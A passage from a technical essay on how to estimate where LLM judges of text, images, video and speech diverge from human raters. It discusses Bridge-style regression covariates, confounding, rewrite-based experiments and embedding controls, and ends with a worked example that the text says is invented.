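Bridge avoids part of this problem by comparing the judge with people. If both reward extra checks equally, the coefficient for length should be near zero, apart from noise. But an unmeasured property can still distort the comparison.

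### Omitted and overlapping covariates

Maia Polo and colleagues describe Bridge's coefficients as "descriptive associations rather than causal effects", because they observed the answers without changing any property. They also warn that leaving out a relevant covariate can make the estimates misleading. This happens when the missing property affects the gap between judge and people and also varies with a covariate in the model.

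Factual accuracy may be such a property. The paper's appendix includes a prompt for scoring factuality, but factuality isn't among the 47 covariates in the BigGen Bench analysis. Suppose each standard deviation of factual errors lowers the judge's score by 0.5 more than it lowers people's, and answers that are one standard deviation longer have 0.6 standard deviations more errors. Length then gets a coefficient of −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3, even if the judge and people treat length itself the same way. Omitting factual errors from the analysis could therefore explain part of Bridge's negative length coefficients on BigGen Bench.

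The paper's robustness test, which used curved effects, can't rule this out. It recovered the coefficients to within 0.02 on average in all but the most extreme case, but its simulated covariates were independent of one another and of the human scores, and none was missing.

Including many similar covariates causes a different problem. Each coefficient gives the effect of changing one property while the others stay fixed, which may rarely happen in real answers. For example, the finding that people value positive sentiment more than judges do on BigGen Bench rests on one covariate, the share of positive words. The same regression contains three other measures of tone, and most of their coefficients are positive. For an answer that is one standard deviation more positive on all four measures, the coefficients add up to between 0.04 and 0.16, depending on the judge. These sums are small and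 in the opposite direction to that finding, so the results don't show that people value a positive tone more overall.

Grouping correlated covariates reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because Bridge's groups can still have correlations of up to 0.7. If two covariates have a correlation of 0.7, each coefficient's standard error is 1/√(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 1.4 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated.

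The effect of a covariate can also depend on the prompt. Suppose half the prompts ask for a full explanation and half ask for a brief one. If an extra standard deviation of length raises the judge's score by 0.4 on the first half and lowers it by 0.4 on the second, the average coefficient is 0, and length seems to have no effect. An analyst can fix this by adding an interaction, a covariate that lets the effect of length differ between the two kinds of prompt. Doing this for all 37 of Bridge's Chatbot Arena covariates would double the number of coefficients to 74, and estimating the existing 37 already takes a lot of data.

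### Covariates scored by another model

A program can count words exactly, but a language model's score for creativity contains errors. In a regression that includes both, those errors shift some of creativity's estimated effect onto word count.

Suppose a judge's score rises by 1 for each standard deviation of true creativity and doesn't directly depend on length. True creativity and length have a correlation of 0.6, and random error makes up half of the variance in measured creativity. With both covariates standardised, regressing the judge's score on measured creativity and length gives creativity a coefficient of 0.55 instead of 1, and length a coefficient of 0.37 instead of 0. Because longer answers tend to be more creative and creativity is measured with error, the regression attributes part of creativity's effect to length.

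Averaging four creativity scores would lower the false length coefficient to 0.17 if their errors were independent. Errors in four scores from the same model are unlikely to be independent, because a model that wrongly scores flowery language as creative will usually do so each time. Bridge's probability-weighted means reduce random variation but not these consistent errors. Maia Polo and colleagues don't compare the scores with human ratings of creativity, so the size of the error is unknown.

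GPT-4o-mini both scores creativity and acts as a judge, which also creates a risk of circularity. If the model favours an answer for some unmeasured reason, that may raise both its verdict and its creativity score. Its creativity coefficient as a judge would then probably differ from the other judges'. On Chatbot Arena, however, the ratio of its creativity coefficient to its length coefficient is typical of all the judges. This is some evidence against an error peculiar to GPT-4o-mini, but many models could misjudge creativity in the same way.

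An analyst can check the scores by having people rate the same property on a sample of answers. Agreement between two language models is easier to measure, but it shows only that they rate the property consistently.

### Changing one property and scoring again

A researcher can edit an answer and score it again instead of relying on a regression. This is easy for some formatting. For example, a program can remove bold markers without changing a word, so any systematic change in score comes from the bolding. Changing tone or length requires rewriting the answer, and a language model that does this tends to change other things too.

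Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a way to correct for these side effects. They studied reward models, which give an answer a numerical score and often supply the training signal for other models. The method has four steps:

1. Label each answer as having or lacking the property.
2. Ask a language model to reverse the property and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to rewrite the new version so that the property returns to its original state.
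4. Subtract the score of the rewritten version without the property from the score of the rewritten version with it, then average over all the answers.

The comparison never uses the original answer's score. The language model has rewritten both versions being compared, so if it fixes spelling whenever it rewrites, both have correct spelling.

The researchers tested this on film reviews by adding typos only to those that started with a vowel, a property that shouldn't matter. The table shows the reward model's scores for two of their examples.

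| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Comparing the two originals gives an apparent effect of −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4 for starting with a vowel. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives an average of −1.0, because GPT-4o corrected the typos in the first review without being asked. Comparing the two rewrites gives a double-rewrite estimate of −0.05. Across the full dataset, this estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other two moved steadily away from zero.

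The proof that double rewriting works assumes that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction, and that they add to the score separately from the property itself. Rewriting for length can easily violate the first assumption. If a language model lengthens answer C by adding three more checks and later shortens it by deleting them, the two versions differ in content as well as length, and double rewriting measures the combined effect of both.

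With a more precise instruction, such as "make this longer without adding information", the experiment would measure the effect of padding instead. Reber and colleagues likewise note, for helpfulness, that the wording of the instruction determines which property the experiment measures. They check this by reading the rewrites, which they acknowledge is subjective.

For several leading reward models of the time, the double-rewrite method estimated a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. The researchers conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of such plain comparisons. This would make sense if the models, like the judge that counts checks, reward content that long answers usually contain. However, the true effect of length on these models' scores is unknown, so the conclusion depends on how GPT-4o lengthened and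 shortened the texts.

Rewriting each of 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60, excluding scoring. The result shows that a property changes the judge's score, but a researcher also needs human ratings of the same pairs of rewrites to tell whether the change is a bias relative to people.

### Embeddings as controls

Analysts could also replace the list of covariates with an embedding of the whole answer, which might capture properties that nobody thought to measure. Maia Polo and colleagues say Bridge could use embeddings, given enough data and a penalty on large coefficients, but they see "no clear advantage" in doing so. A developer couldn't learn what to fix from the coefficients on an embedding's numbers. That matters less when the goal is prediction, as when Li and colleagues use embedding components to predict a judge's reliability.

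Using embeddings as controls is riskier, because an embedding of a good answer also contains information about what makes it good. If an analyst controls for embeddings when estimating how much better D is than C, the controls may absorb the effect of the three extra checks. This is the same mistake as controlling for length, but it is harder to notice because no single covariate is labelled "useful checks".

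If the analyst wants the effect of length alone, holding the checks fixed is correct, but the embedding may encode length. A regression estimates the effect of length by comparing long and short answers that are otherwise alike. If the embedding predicts length perfectly, no long answer has the same embedding as a short one, so there is nothing to compare, which statisticians call a failure of overlap. A weaker embedding would leave some overlap but might miss important differences between the answers.

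Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal activity into features that people can often name. They generated 607,500 texts by strengthening one feature at a time as a model wrote, and compared texts in which the feature was especially strong with those in which it was especially weak. Ordinary embeddings predicted almost perfectly which group a text belonged to.

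Their main remedy is to remove the feature from the embedding before using the embedding as a control. For each number in the embedding, they predict its value from the text's group and subtract the prediction. In simulations with a true average effect of 5, this adjustment substantially reduced the error compared with using the full embedding.

That test favours the method, because Feldman and colleagues generated the simulated outcomes from the cleaned embeddings. Subtracting each group's average also removes the average differences between the groups in everything else. Suppose long answers are 2 levels more formal than short ones, and each level of formality adds 1 point to the judge's score. After the subtraction, both groups have the same average formality, so the regression attributes the 2 points that came from formality to length. In a linear regression, this gives the same result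 as comparing the groups' average scores with no controls. The method should therefore work best when the process that generates the texts changes little besides the target feature.

### Texts that a model generates or repeats

Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, handle the overlap problem differently. Their method uses the internal representation of the model that produced the text:

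1. An open-weight model writes each text, or repeats an existing text word for word.
2. The researcher saves the model's representation of the text. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this is 4,096 numbers for the last token.
3. A neural network compresses those numbers into a summary and uses it to predict the text's score with and without the property.
4. A separate model uses the summary to estimate the probability that the text has the property.
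5. A formula combines these predictions with the actual scores.

Step 3 trains the network only to predict scores. This training does not encourage the summary to keep information that affects the score only through the property, which helps preserve overlap. Earlier methods based on BERT, an older language model, trained their representations to predict the property as well.

For a text that has the property, the formula in step 5 is:

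estimated effect = predicted score with the property − predicted score without it + (actual score − predicted score with it) / probability of having it

Suppose the predictions are 62 and 57, the actual score is 64 and the probability is 0.5. The estimate is (62 − 57) + (64 − 62)/0.5 = 9. With a probability of 0.01 it would be 5 + 2/0.01 = 205, so when overlap is poor, a prediction error of 2 points can shift the estimate by 200. Such corrections average out over many texts only if the probabilities aren't extreme.

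Imai and Nakamura applied the method to 5,291 voter ratings, from 0 to 100, of short biographies of political candidates. They asked how much mentioning a military background changed the rating.

| Method | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and Nakamura's | 4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| BERT, using only predicted scores | −4.3 | −4.3 to −4.2 |
| BERT, with a correction for prediction errors | 45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |

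An effect of 45.7 points is implausibly large. For the BERT methods, every estimated probability of a military background was below 0.01 or above 0.99, so overlap had failed completely. An effect of 4.9 is more plausible and agrees in direction with an earlier analysis of the same data, but nobody knows the true value. In simulations where the true effect was known, the new method had the smallest errors, and its confidence intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time.

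Those results require separability, Imai and Nakamura's term for being able to change the property without changing any other relevant feature of the text. When they deliberately violated this assumption, all the methods performed poorly. A military background is fairly easy to separate from the rest of a biography. Length is harder to separate from content, because a writer can pad an explanation of three checks to 120 words but can't explain six checks in ten words.

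The researchers recommend looking for estimated probabilities close to 0 or 1, which are a sign that separability has failed. They also suggest changing only the property in some texts, collecting new scores and checking whether the estimated effect stays the same. This requires another survey with human raters, but only more model calls with an LLM judge.

The method needs an open-weight model to produce or repeat the texts, and its summary is hard to interpret. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025), which describes the same approach, notes that many summaries can be equally valid. A researcher can therefore learn the effect of military background without knowing which other features the analysis controlled for.

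### Properties found in preference data

All these methods test a property that someone has already chosen. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses language models to propose the properties. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired answers from two systems and suggests ways they differ, such as formal versus friendly. Two other models then decide which answer in each pair has more of each property. They judge every pair in both orders, and a model's verdict counts as a tie if it depends on the order.

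The method drops a property if the two judges' kappa is below 0.2, a low threshold, or if the property barely distinguishes the systems. It then looks for new properties in the pairs that the current properties don't distinguish.

On conversations with Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, the resulting properties predicted which system wrote which answer 80% of the time, but which answer people preferred only 61% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. Many of the differences between the systems therefore seem to have had little effect on which answer people preferred. In some other datasets, the preferences came from language models, so properties that predict those preferences may be poor predictors of what people prefer.

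Other methods start from the preferences instead of the differences between two systems. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a set of preferences into written principles, which may help reveal annotators' biases. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find readable features in seven preference datasets. A related paper, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal in six datasets. One example of a concept is an answer with several paragraphs and headers. If a few concepts account for much of the signal, an analyst may not need 47 covariates.

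Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that annotators express. For example, if both answers in every pair are about the same length, we can learn almost nothing from the dataset about whether people like long answers, so the lack of a length effect isn't evidence that length doesn't matter.

To look for bias, an analyst could run one of these methods on a judge's choices and on people's choices for the same pairs. A property that predicts the judge's choices but not people's may be a bias. However, this shows only an association, and omitted or overlapping covariates can cause the same problems as in Bridge. Testing the property on new pairs guards against chance patterns, and editing answers can then show whether the property itself changes the judge's verdict.

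Automatic discovery can also miss differences that its models can't detect. Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's list with ten differences that human annotators had found between ChatGPT's answers and people's. VibeCheck found most of them but missed that ChatGPT may fabricate facts, which the researchers attributed to a weakness of the GPT model that proposed the properties. A language model that can't recognise a fabrication is unlikely to propose fabrication as a covariate, so that covariate has to come from a person or from checking the answers against sources.

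## Constructing covariates for images, video and audio

Maia Polo and colleagues say Bridge could also handle images, video and audio, but warn that constructing meaningful covariates for these media "may be more challenging".

Text is already divided into words that carry meaning, so even counting them gives a usable covariate. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is about 3.1 million numbers, three per pixel, and none of them means anything alone. Shifting a detailed picture one pixel to the left changes most of those numbers, though hardly anyone would notice. Ten seconds of sound at 24,000 samples per second is 240,000 numbers. An analyst has to turn these numbers into something a viewer or listener would recognise, which can introduce errors that counting words doesn't.

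Video and sound change over time, so a single number for a clip has to summarise a sequence. The right value often depends on the request, since darkness is a fault in a product photograph but suits a night scene.

### Candidates for each medium

| Medium | Property | Simple measurement | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Brightness | average brightness of the pixels | whether the scene should be dark |
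| Image | Contrast | spread of pixel brightness | which part of the picture stands out |
| Image | Resolution | width and height in pixels | blur in an enlarged small image |
| Image | Visible text | characters found by text-recognition software | garbled lettering |
| Image | Object count | objects found by a detection model | merged or half-formed objects |
| Image | Style | a model's label | mixtures of styles |
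| Video | Duration | seconds | whether anything happens |
| Video | Motion | movement between frames | whether the camera or the subject moved |
| Video | Cuts | abrupt changes between frames | the difference between a cut and a flash |
| Video | Flicker | brightness change between neighbouring frames | flashes that the prompt asked for |
| Audio | Loudness | average level, adjusted for human hearing | sudden jumps within a clip |
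| Audio | Speaking rate | transcribed words per second | where the pauses fall |
| Audio | Pitch | average frequency of the voice | whether the voice is flat or lively |
| Audio | Noise | background level relative to the speech | rain that the prompt asked for |
| Audio | Accent | a listener's or model's label | how familiar the accent is to the rater |

Brightness and contrast are the image covariates most like a word count. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a picture that is half black and half white has an average brightness of 0.5, and so does a uniformly mid-grey one. Contrast, measured as the standard deviation of brightness, is 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second.

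Motion is harder to reduce to one number. The usual measurement, optical flow, estimates how far each part of the picture moves between frames. It can reveal a frozen video, such as a Sora 2 clip that Liang and colleagues use as an example. But a camera panning across a motionless crowd also produces a lot of flow. *Stream4D* (2026) therefore instructs its judge to count only the movement of objects or people, not camera pans or flickering texture, and to make a frozen video lose the comparison however stable it looks. An analyst may need separate covariates for subject movement, camera movement and flicker, because a judge could reward one and penalise another.

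Averages over time can hide differences between recordings. Thirty words in 12 seconds is 2.5 words per second, whether the speaker keeps a steady pace or says them all in six seconds and then stays silent. Adding the share of silence as a second covariate would separate these recordings.

The effect of a speaker's accent on ratings depends on the listener's accent too. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), listeners gave higher ratings for speaker and accent similarity when they shared the speaker's accent. Sharing an accent didn't affect naturalness ratings for recordings of real speech, but it did once the analysis included computer-generated speech. If an analyst includes the speaker's accent as a covariate but not the listener's, its coefficient will depend on who the listeners were.

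### When the right value depends on the prompt

An interaction, such as between brightness and night scenes, can account for the prompt. So can a measure of how far each image is from a suitable value.

Suppose image A has a brightness of 0.10 and image B has 0.45. If 0.15 suits the prompt "a street at midnight", A is 0.05 away from it and B is 0.30 away. If 0.80 suits "a white vase in a bright studio", the distances are 0.70 and 0.35, so B is now closer. The analyst has to find the target brightness for each prompt. The median brightness of many images generated from the same prompt is easy to compute, but it will be too high if most generators make their night scenes too bright, so it is safer to ask people what brightness suits the prompt.

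Some benchmarks already store this kind of information. Kim and colleagues describe each edit in AVENUE, so an analyst can tell that a quieter engine is correct for one request and a fault for another. In *WorldJen* (2026), a language model scores how well each prompt can expose a given fault, on a scale from 1 to 10. For example, a prompt needs fast or complex motion to reveal stuttering. An analyst could use these scores to decide which prompts are informative about a covariate.

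A property may be irrelevant to a prompt. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had people compare pairs of generated images on six attributes and overall. Raters often marked style as "not relevant" when the prompt didn't name one. Recording those cases as "no difference" could make style look less important than it is, while dropping them would limit the result to prompts where style matters.

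Many video prompts don't mention sound, so it often has no clear target. Liang and colleagues found that in these cases Sora 2 sometimes added narration, while Veo 3 often added background music. Neither choice contradicts the prompt, so only people's reactions can show which is better.

### Signals, model scores and embeddings

An analyst can measure a signal directly, have a model score an attribute, or compute an embedding.

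| Covariate | Meaning | Reliability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured signal | clear but often superficial | gives the same value every time | very low |
| Attribute scored by a model | close to what people care about | contains errors that may be hard to detect | at least one model call per output |
| Embedding | individual numbers have no clear meaning | repeatable, but may miss small faults | low to compute, but fitting it takes many human labels |

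Model-scored attributes are attractive because no simple program can measure whether a hand looks right. But the scores can be poor. In Parthasarathy and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's ratings had these correlations with human ratings:

| Attribute | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Requested objects are present | 0.50 |
| Composition | 0.47 |
| Anatomy | 0.40 |
| Aesthetics | 0.38 |
| Visual artefacts | 0.35 |
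| Style | 0.34 |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and noise in the human ratings also lowers these figures because only one person rated each pair. The figures still suggest a lot of error in the covariates. As with creativity scores for text, this error would shift part of one property's estimated effect onto properties correlated with it. For example, if images with fewer artefacts tend to be sharper, the estimated effect of sharpness would include part of the effect of artefacts.

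An easy way to check a judge is to have it score real recordings. *T2AV-Compass* (2025) did this with 100 real videos, which scored above 90 out of 100 on most measures of whether the picture followed the description, but only 83.5 for sound effects. The paper suggests that the judge may detect sound effects poorly or penalise background noise too heavily. An analyst who used the sound-effects score as a covariate would include any such errors in it.

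Embeddings are most useful for detecting whether something has changed. Kim and colleagues gave editing systems 50 clips with instructions to change nothing, then measured how much of the original sound survived, using both their judge's answers and CLAP, a model that computes embeddings of sound. Both measures ranked the five set-ups in the same order. The worst scored 48.3 out of 100 from the judge and had a CLAP similarity of 0.721, while the best scored 85.0 and had a similarity of 0.886. But a lower similarity doesn't show whether the sound became quieter, noisier or completely different. Whole embeddings used as controls can also absorb the quality difference under study, as they can for text.

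### Faults that neither model detects

A judge and the model that scores a covariate may miss the same things. In *VibeVideoBench*, Diao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested for such blind spots by damaging finished videos. They made ten faulty versions of each of 30 videos and gave one of their judges 15 videos with each fault, without telling it to expect faults.

The judge's reports identified every picture fault, including black frames, heavy blur and a frozen picture, in all 15 videos, and its rating for the most relevant quality fell by 1.5 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale. The reports identified a silent stretch in 7 of 15 videos. None mentioned the delay when the sound was 0.5 or 1.5 seconds late, and many described the synchronisation as good. The average rating fell by 0.11 and 0.16 points respectively, but re-encoding a video and judging it again had changed its rating by 0.12.

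Suppose people mark down out-of-sync clips but an LLM judge doesn't. To explain the gap, an analyst asks a model similar to the judge to score synchronisation and uses the scores as a covariate. But this model scores the out-of-sync clips the same as the rest, so the covariate's coefficient will be near zero, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that timing doesn't explain the gap. Adding another model with the same weakness would make this conclusion look more secure.

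A measurement that doesn't rely on a similar model avoids the problem. Diao and colleagues knew the delays exactly because they had added them. For ordinary clips, an analyst could use a specialised tool such as Synchformer or have people label a sample.

Small faults can disappear in the same way. *Artifact-Bench* (2026) explains that a model may lose a tiny distorted area when it compresses the image into fewer tokens. If the covariate model compresses images similarly, it will probably miss the distortion too.

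Sampling frames can hide even constant flicker from a judge. Suppose a clip at 24 frames per second alternates in brightness between 0.4 and 0.6 from one frame to the next. The average change between neighbouring frames is 0.2, and people see strong flicker. Frames twelve apart have the same brightness, so a judge that receives two frames per second gets no evidence of the flicker.

If the analyst measures flicker on the full clip, the regression can correctly show that the judge penalises it less than people do, but this is because the judge receives only sampled frames, not because it tolerates flicker. If the analyst measures flicker on the sampled frames, the covariate is zero and uninformative. Computing it both ways shows how much flicker the judge never received.

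Evidence on how much the frame rate matters is mixed. *The Flip Test* (2026) gave its judges eight frames per second because the default of one missed brief events, such as a ball dropping into a pipe. But in *KeyFrame-Compass* (2026), judging the same videos at two, four and eight frames per second changed the scores only slightly. Both results make sense if most faults last longer than half a second. Average scores can also stay steady while the scores of individual videos change.

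Sampling frames may make a judge harsher. In *Co-Director* (2026), a judge agreed less well with people on visual quality than on more complex qualities. The paper attributes this to brief distortions, which people watching at normal speed often found less disruptive but which the judge, examining frames, penalised strictly. A judge may therefore miss most brief faults but overreact to those that fall on a sampled frame.

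### Altering images

Some controlled edits are easier for images than for text. A program can brighten a picture without redrawing anything in it.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, made 500 images, 100 for each of five kinds of scene, and had people score how well each matched its instruction. They altered some details in the instructions before generating the images, so that some images matched the original instruction well and others badly. Eight judges then scored the images before and after changes that shouldn't affect the match. These are GPT-4.1's average scores:

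| Scene | Original | Brighter | Black border | Boxes drawn around objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.65 | 1.72 | 1.77 | 1.90 |
| Animals | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| Illustrations | 1.62 | 1.69 | 1.66 | 1.60 |
| Indoor | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.85 | 2.01 |
| Outdoor | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.85 | not tested |

Brightness raised the scores by at most 0.08 points for indoor scenes and had no effect for outdoor ones. Boxes had a larger effect, especially on GPT-4o, whose average score for indoor scenes rose from 1.14 to 2.05. Writing the full instruction on the image raised the average score for every judge and kind of scene. Telling GPT-4.1-mini to ignore superficial changes reduced the effect of a black border only from 10.4% to 10.1%.

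Hwang and colleagues overstate some of their results when they conclude that all the judges are consistently vulnerable. For GPT-4o-mini, scores rose in 65% of the combinations of scene and change, but about half would rise by chance if the changes had no effect. Percentage increases also look large when the original scores are low, as with GPT-4o's 78% increase for animals with boxes, which was about half a point.

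Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, added two safeguards in their study of 1,196 images that AI systems had edited on request. First, they had models and people check that each visual change left the requested edit intact. Second, they measured how much ratings varied without any visual change. They ran a sham test, in which an image went through the same procedure with nothing added, and a retest, in which the judge rated 200 unaltered samples again.

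The table shows the average size of the change, up or down, in 1-to-10 ratings of how well an edit preserved the rest of the image.

| Change | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More saturated colours | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Brightness | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Border | 1.35 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Small sticker | 1.95 | 0.89 | 1.64 | 1.76 |
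| Nothing (sham) | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 1.69 |
| Nothing (retest) | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 1.51 |

GPT-5.5's ratings changed by 0.72 when brightness changed, but by 0.91 on a retest with the same images, so the 0.72 isn't evidence of a bias. The effect of saturation didn't clearly exceed the noise for any of the five judges tested. Gemini's ratings varied about twice as much when the images were unchanged as when their brightness changed. Brightening an image shouldn't make ratings steadier, so the noise probably differed between batches of requests, which makes Gemini's results hard to interpret.

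The sticker covered at most 4% of the image but shifted ratings more than any change to colour, brightness or framing did. This is less clearly a bias. The checks tested whether the sticker altered the requested edit, but this rating measures whether the rest of the image stayed the same, so a judge could reasonably mark down a sticker that nobody requested.

The two studies suggest that it is more important to include covariates for text, boxes and other added objects than for overall brightness or colour. Neither study gives coefficients that an analyst could use in Bridge, because neither had people rate the altered images in the same way as the judges did.

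Researchers can also build images whose properties they already know. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) created images with ten sliders and had four models choose repeatedly between a current image and an altered one. The goal was to find which settings the models associated with words such as "beautiful" or "expensive". The slider positions serve as covariates with no measurement error, but the results may not carry over to images that lack such controls.

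### Altering speech

For speech, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested six judges and asked 15 people to compare some of the same kinds of pairs. The table shows how often the altered clip won, averaged over the five judges that could compare clips, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Altered clip and comparison | Judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder, against the original | 57.8% | 61.2% |
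| Fuller wording, against a concise version | 70.7% | 54.7% |
| Happy delivery, against neutral | 53.1% | 40.7% |
| Sad delivery, against neutral | 40.3% | 21.7% |

Huo and colleagues call the preference for louder speech a shortcut because turning up the volume doesn't improve the speech. By Bridge's standard, there is no clear gap between LLM judges and people, since people preferred the louder clips at least as often. The original clips were quiet, and making them 6 decibels louder brought them close to the level of the researchers' emotional recordings, so the result may not apply to clips that are already loud.

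Duration alone doesn't explain the preference for the fuller wording. When padded with silence to the length of the fuller clip, the concise clip won only 41% of comparisons with its unpadded version. Repeating the concise sentence gave 46%. The fuller clip still beat a silence-padded clip of the same length 70% of the time. An analyst who included duration as the only covariate would therefore miss the cause of the preference.

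The human sample covers only 60 pairs, 12 of them for loudness, while the judges compared 80 pairs for loudness and 149 for wording. The difference for wording is large enough to be convincing, but smaller differences could come from the choice of pairs.

The effect of a covariate can also depend on whether the judge rates clips or compares them directly. Adding a second of silence to both ends of a clip barely changed the rating from one judge, UniSRM, but it preferred the padded version in only 7% of direct comparisons. A regression on ratings would have shown almost no effect of silence.

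Reading the critiques wouldn't have revealed these effects either. UniSRM's explanations never used the words "loud", "loudness" or "volume", even though louder clips won more often, so the analyst has to propose loudness as a covariate.

Huo and colleagues found no preference between male and female speakers or between North American and British accents. They point out that this doesn't rule out effects for other accents.

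### Text answers about media

The experiments above had judges assess images, videos or speech. Many similar studies examine text that a model writes about media, so their results can't provide coefficients for a judge that assesses the media directly.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), for example, varied the accent in spoken questions and had judges compare the written answers. Answers to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of comparisons, the lowest share of any accent. Because the accent is in the prompt, this result concerns how well the models answer and doesn't conflict with Huo and colleagues' finding about how judges score voices. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), changing the speaking rate of spoken test questions affected models' answers more than changing the volume did. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tests judges, but mostly on text answers about images.

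Studies of text answers can suggest what a judge may fail to perceive. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), a model said a candle was melting when the video was reversed and showed it growing. Brkic, Filali Razzouki and colleagues (2025), in *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter*, found that the choice of frames affects how well small models answer questions about videos. An analyst could use both findings to choose which faults to plant in videos to test a judge before relying on it.

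### An illustrative study of image pairs

The study below is an invented example of how the parts fit together. An analyst collects 3,000 prompts, 300 of them for night scenes, and generates two images for each. One person chooses the better image in each pair. A judge compares every pair in both orders. The analyst averages the judge's probabilities and converts them to latent scores.

The covariates are differences between image A and image B, in standard deviations. Three are brightness, the amount of visible text and the number of requested objects that are missing. The fourth equals the brightness difference for night scenes and 0 for all others. The fitted equation, in Bridge's form, is:

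judge's latent preference for A = 1.25 × human latent preference + 0.30 × brightness + 0.20 × brightness at night + 0.25 × visible text + 0.30 × missing objects

The positive coefficient for missing objects means that the judge penalises them less than people do.

One prompt is for an image of a lighthouse at night with two boats. Image A is brighter, has a caption and shows only one boat. Image B is darker and shows both boats.

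| Covariate | A minus B | Coefficient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Brightness at night | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Visible text | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Missing objects | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total | | | 1.30 |

The judge gives A a 70% chance of being better, so its latent preference is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The predicted human preference is (0.85 − 1.30)/1.25 = −0.36, which gives A a sigmoid(−0.36) ≈ 41% chance of being preferred by humans. The correction therefore changes the predicted winner from A to B.

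The analyst should check the covariates before trusting the coefficients. People can count the objects and read the text in a few hundred images to see how often the software is wrong. Errors are especially damaging if they depend on another covariate, for example if the detection model misses more boats in dark images.

Prompt-dependent covariates also need enough prompts of each kind, and a random sample may not supply them. With n human choices, a coefficient that has been divided by 1.25 has a standard error of at least about 2/√n. For brightness in the 2,700 ordinary scenes, that is 0.04, small compared with the effect of 0.30/1.25 = 0.24. The extra effect at night is 0.20/1.25 = 0.16, but its standard error is √(4/300 + 4/2,700) ≈ 0.12, so the extra effect could easily be due to chance. Splitting the same 3,000 prompts evenly between night and other scenes would reduce the standard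 error to 0.07.

Differences between image generators can also distort the brightness coefficient. Parthasarathy and colleagues' pairs came from 14 generators, and a similar mix here could include one that makes bright images in a style the judge favours. The regression would then attribute the style's effect to brightness. The analyst can add each generator's identity to the regression, or check whether the coefficient persists in pairs where both images come from the same generator.

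The analyst should also measure the judge's noise, using repeated requests and unchanged copies of the images. Asking in both orders is essential, because in Huang and colleagues' tests, swapping the order reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5's verdicts, while repeating the same request reversed 10.5%. Random error can also produce a false coefficient for brightness in Bridge, as it can for length, so the analyst should also regress the judge's latent preference directly on brightness.

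The strongest check is to edit the images. The analyst brightens image A by one standard deviation in each of the 300 night pairs, then has the judge and five new people compare the original and edited pairs. If the equation is right, the judge's shift towards A minus 1.25 times people's shift should be about 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. For example, the judge might move 0.10 towards the brighter image while people move 0.32 away from it, which gives 0.10 − 1.25 × (−0.32) = 0.50. With 1,500 human choices for each version, the standard error of people's shift would be roughly 0.07, so a shift of 0.32 would be easy to distinguish from zero. This result would mean that the judge hardly responds to brightness and that the gap exists mainly because people dislike overly bright night scenes.
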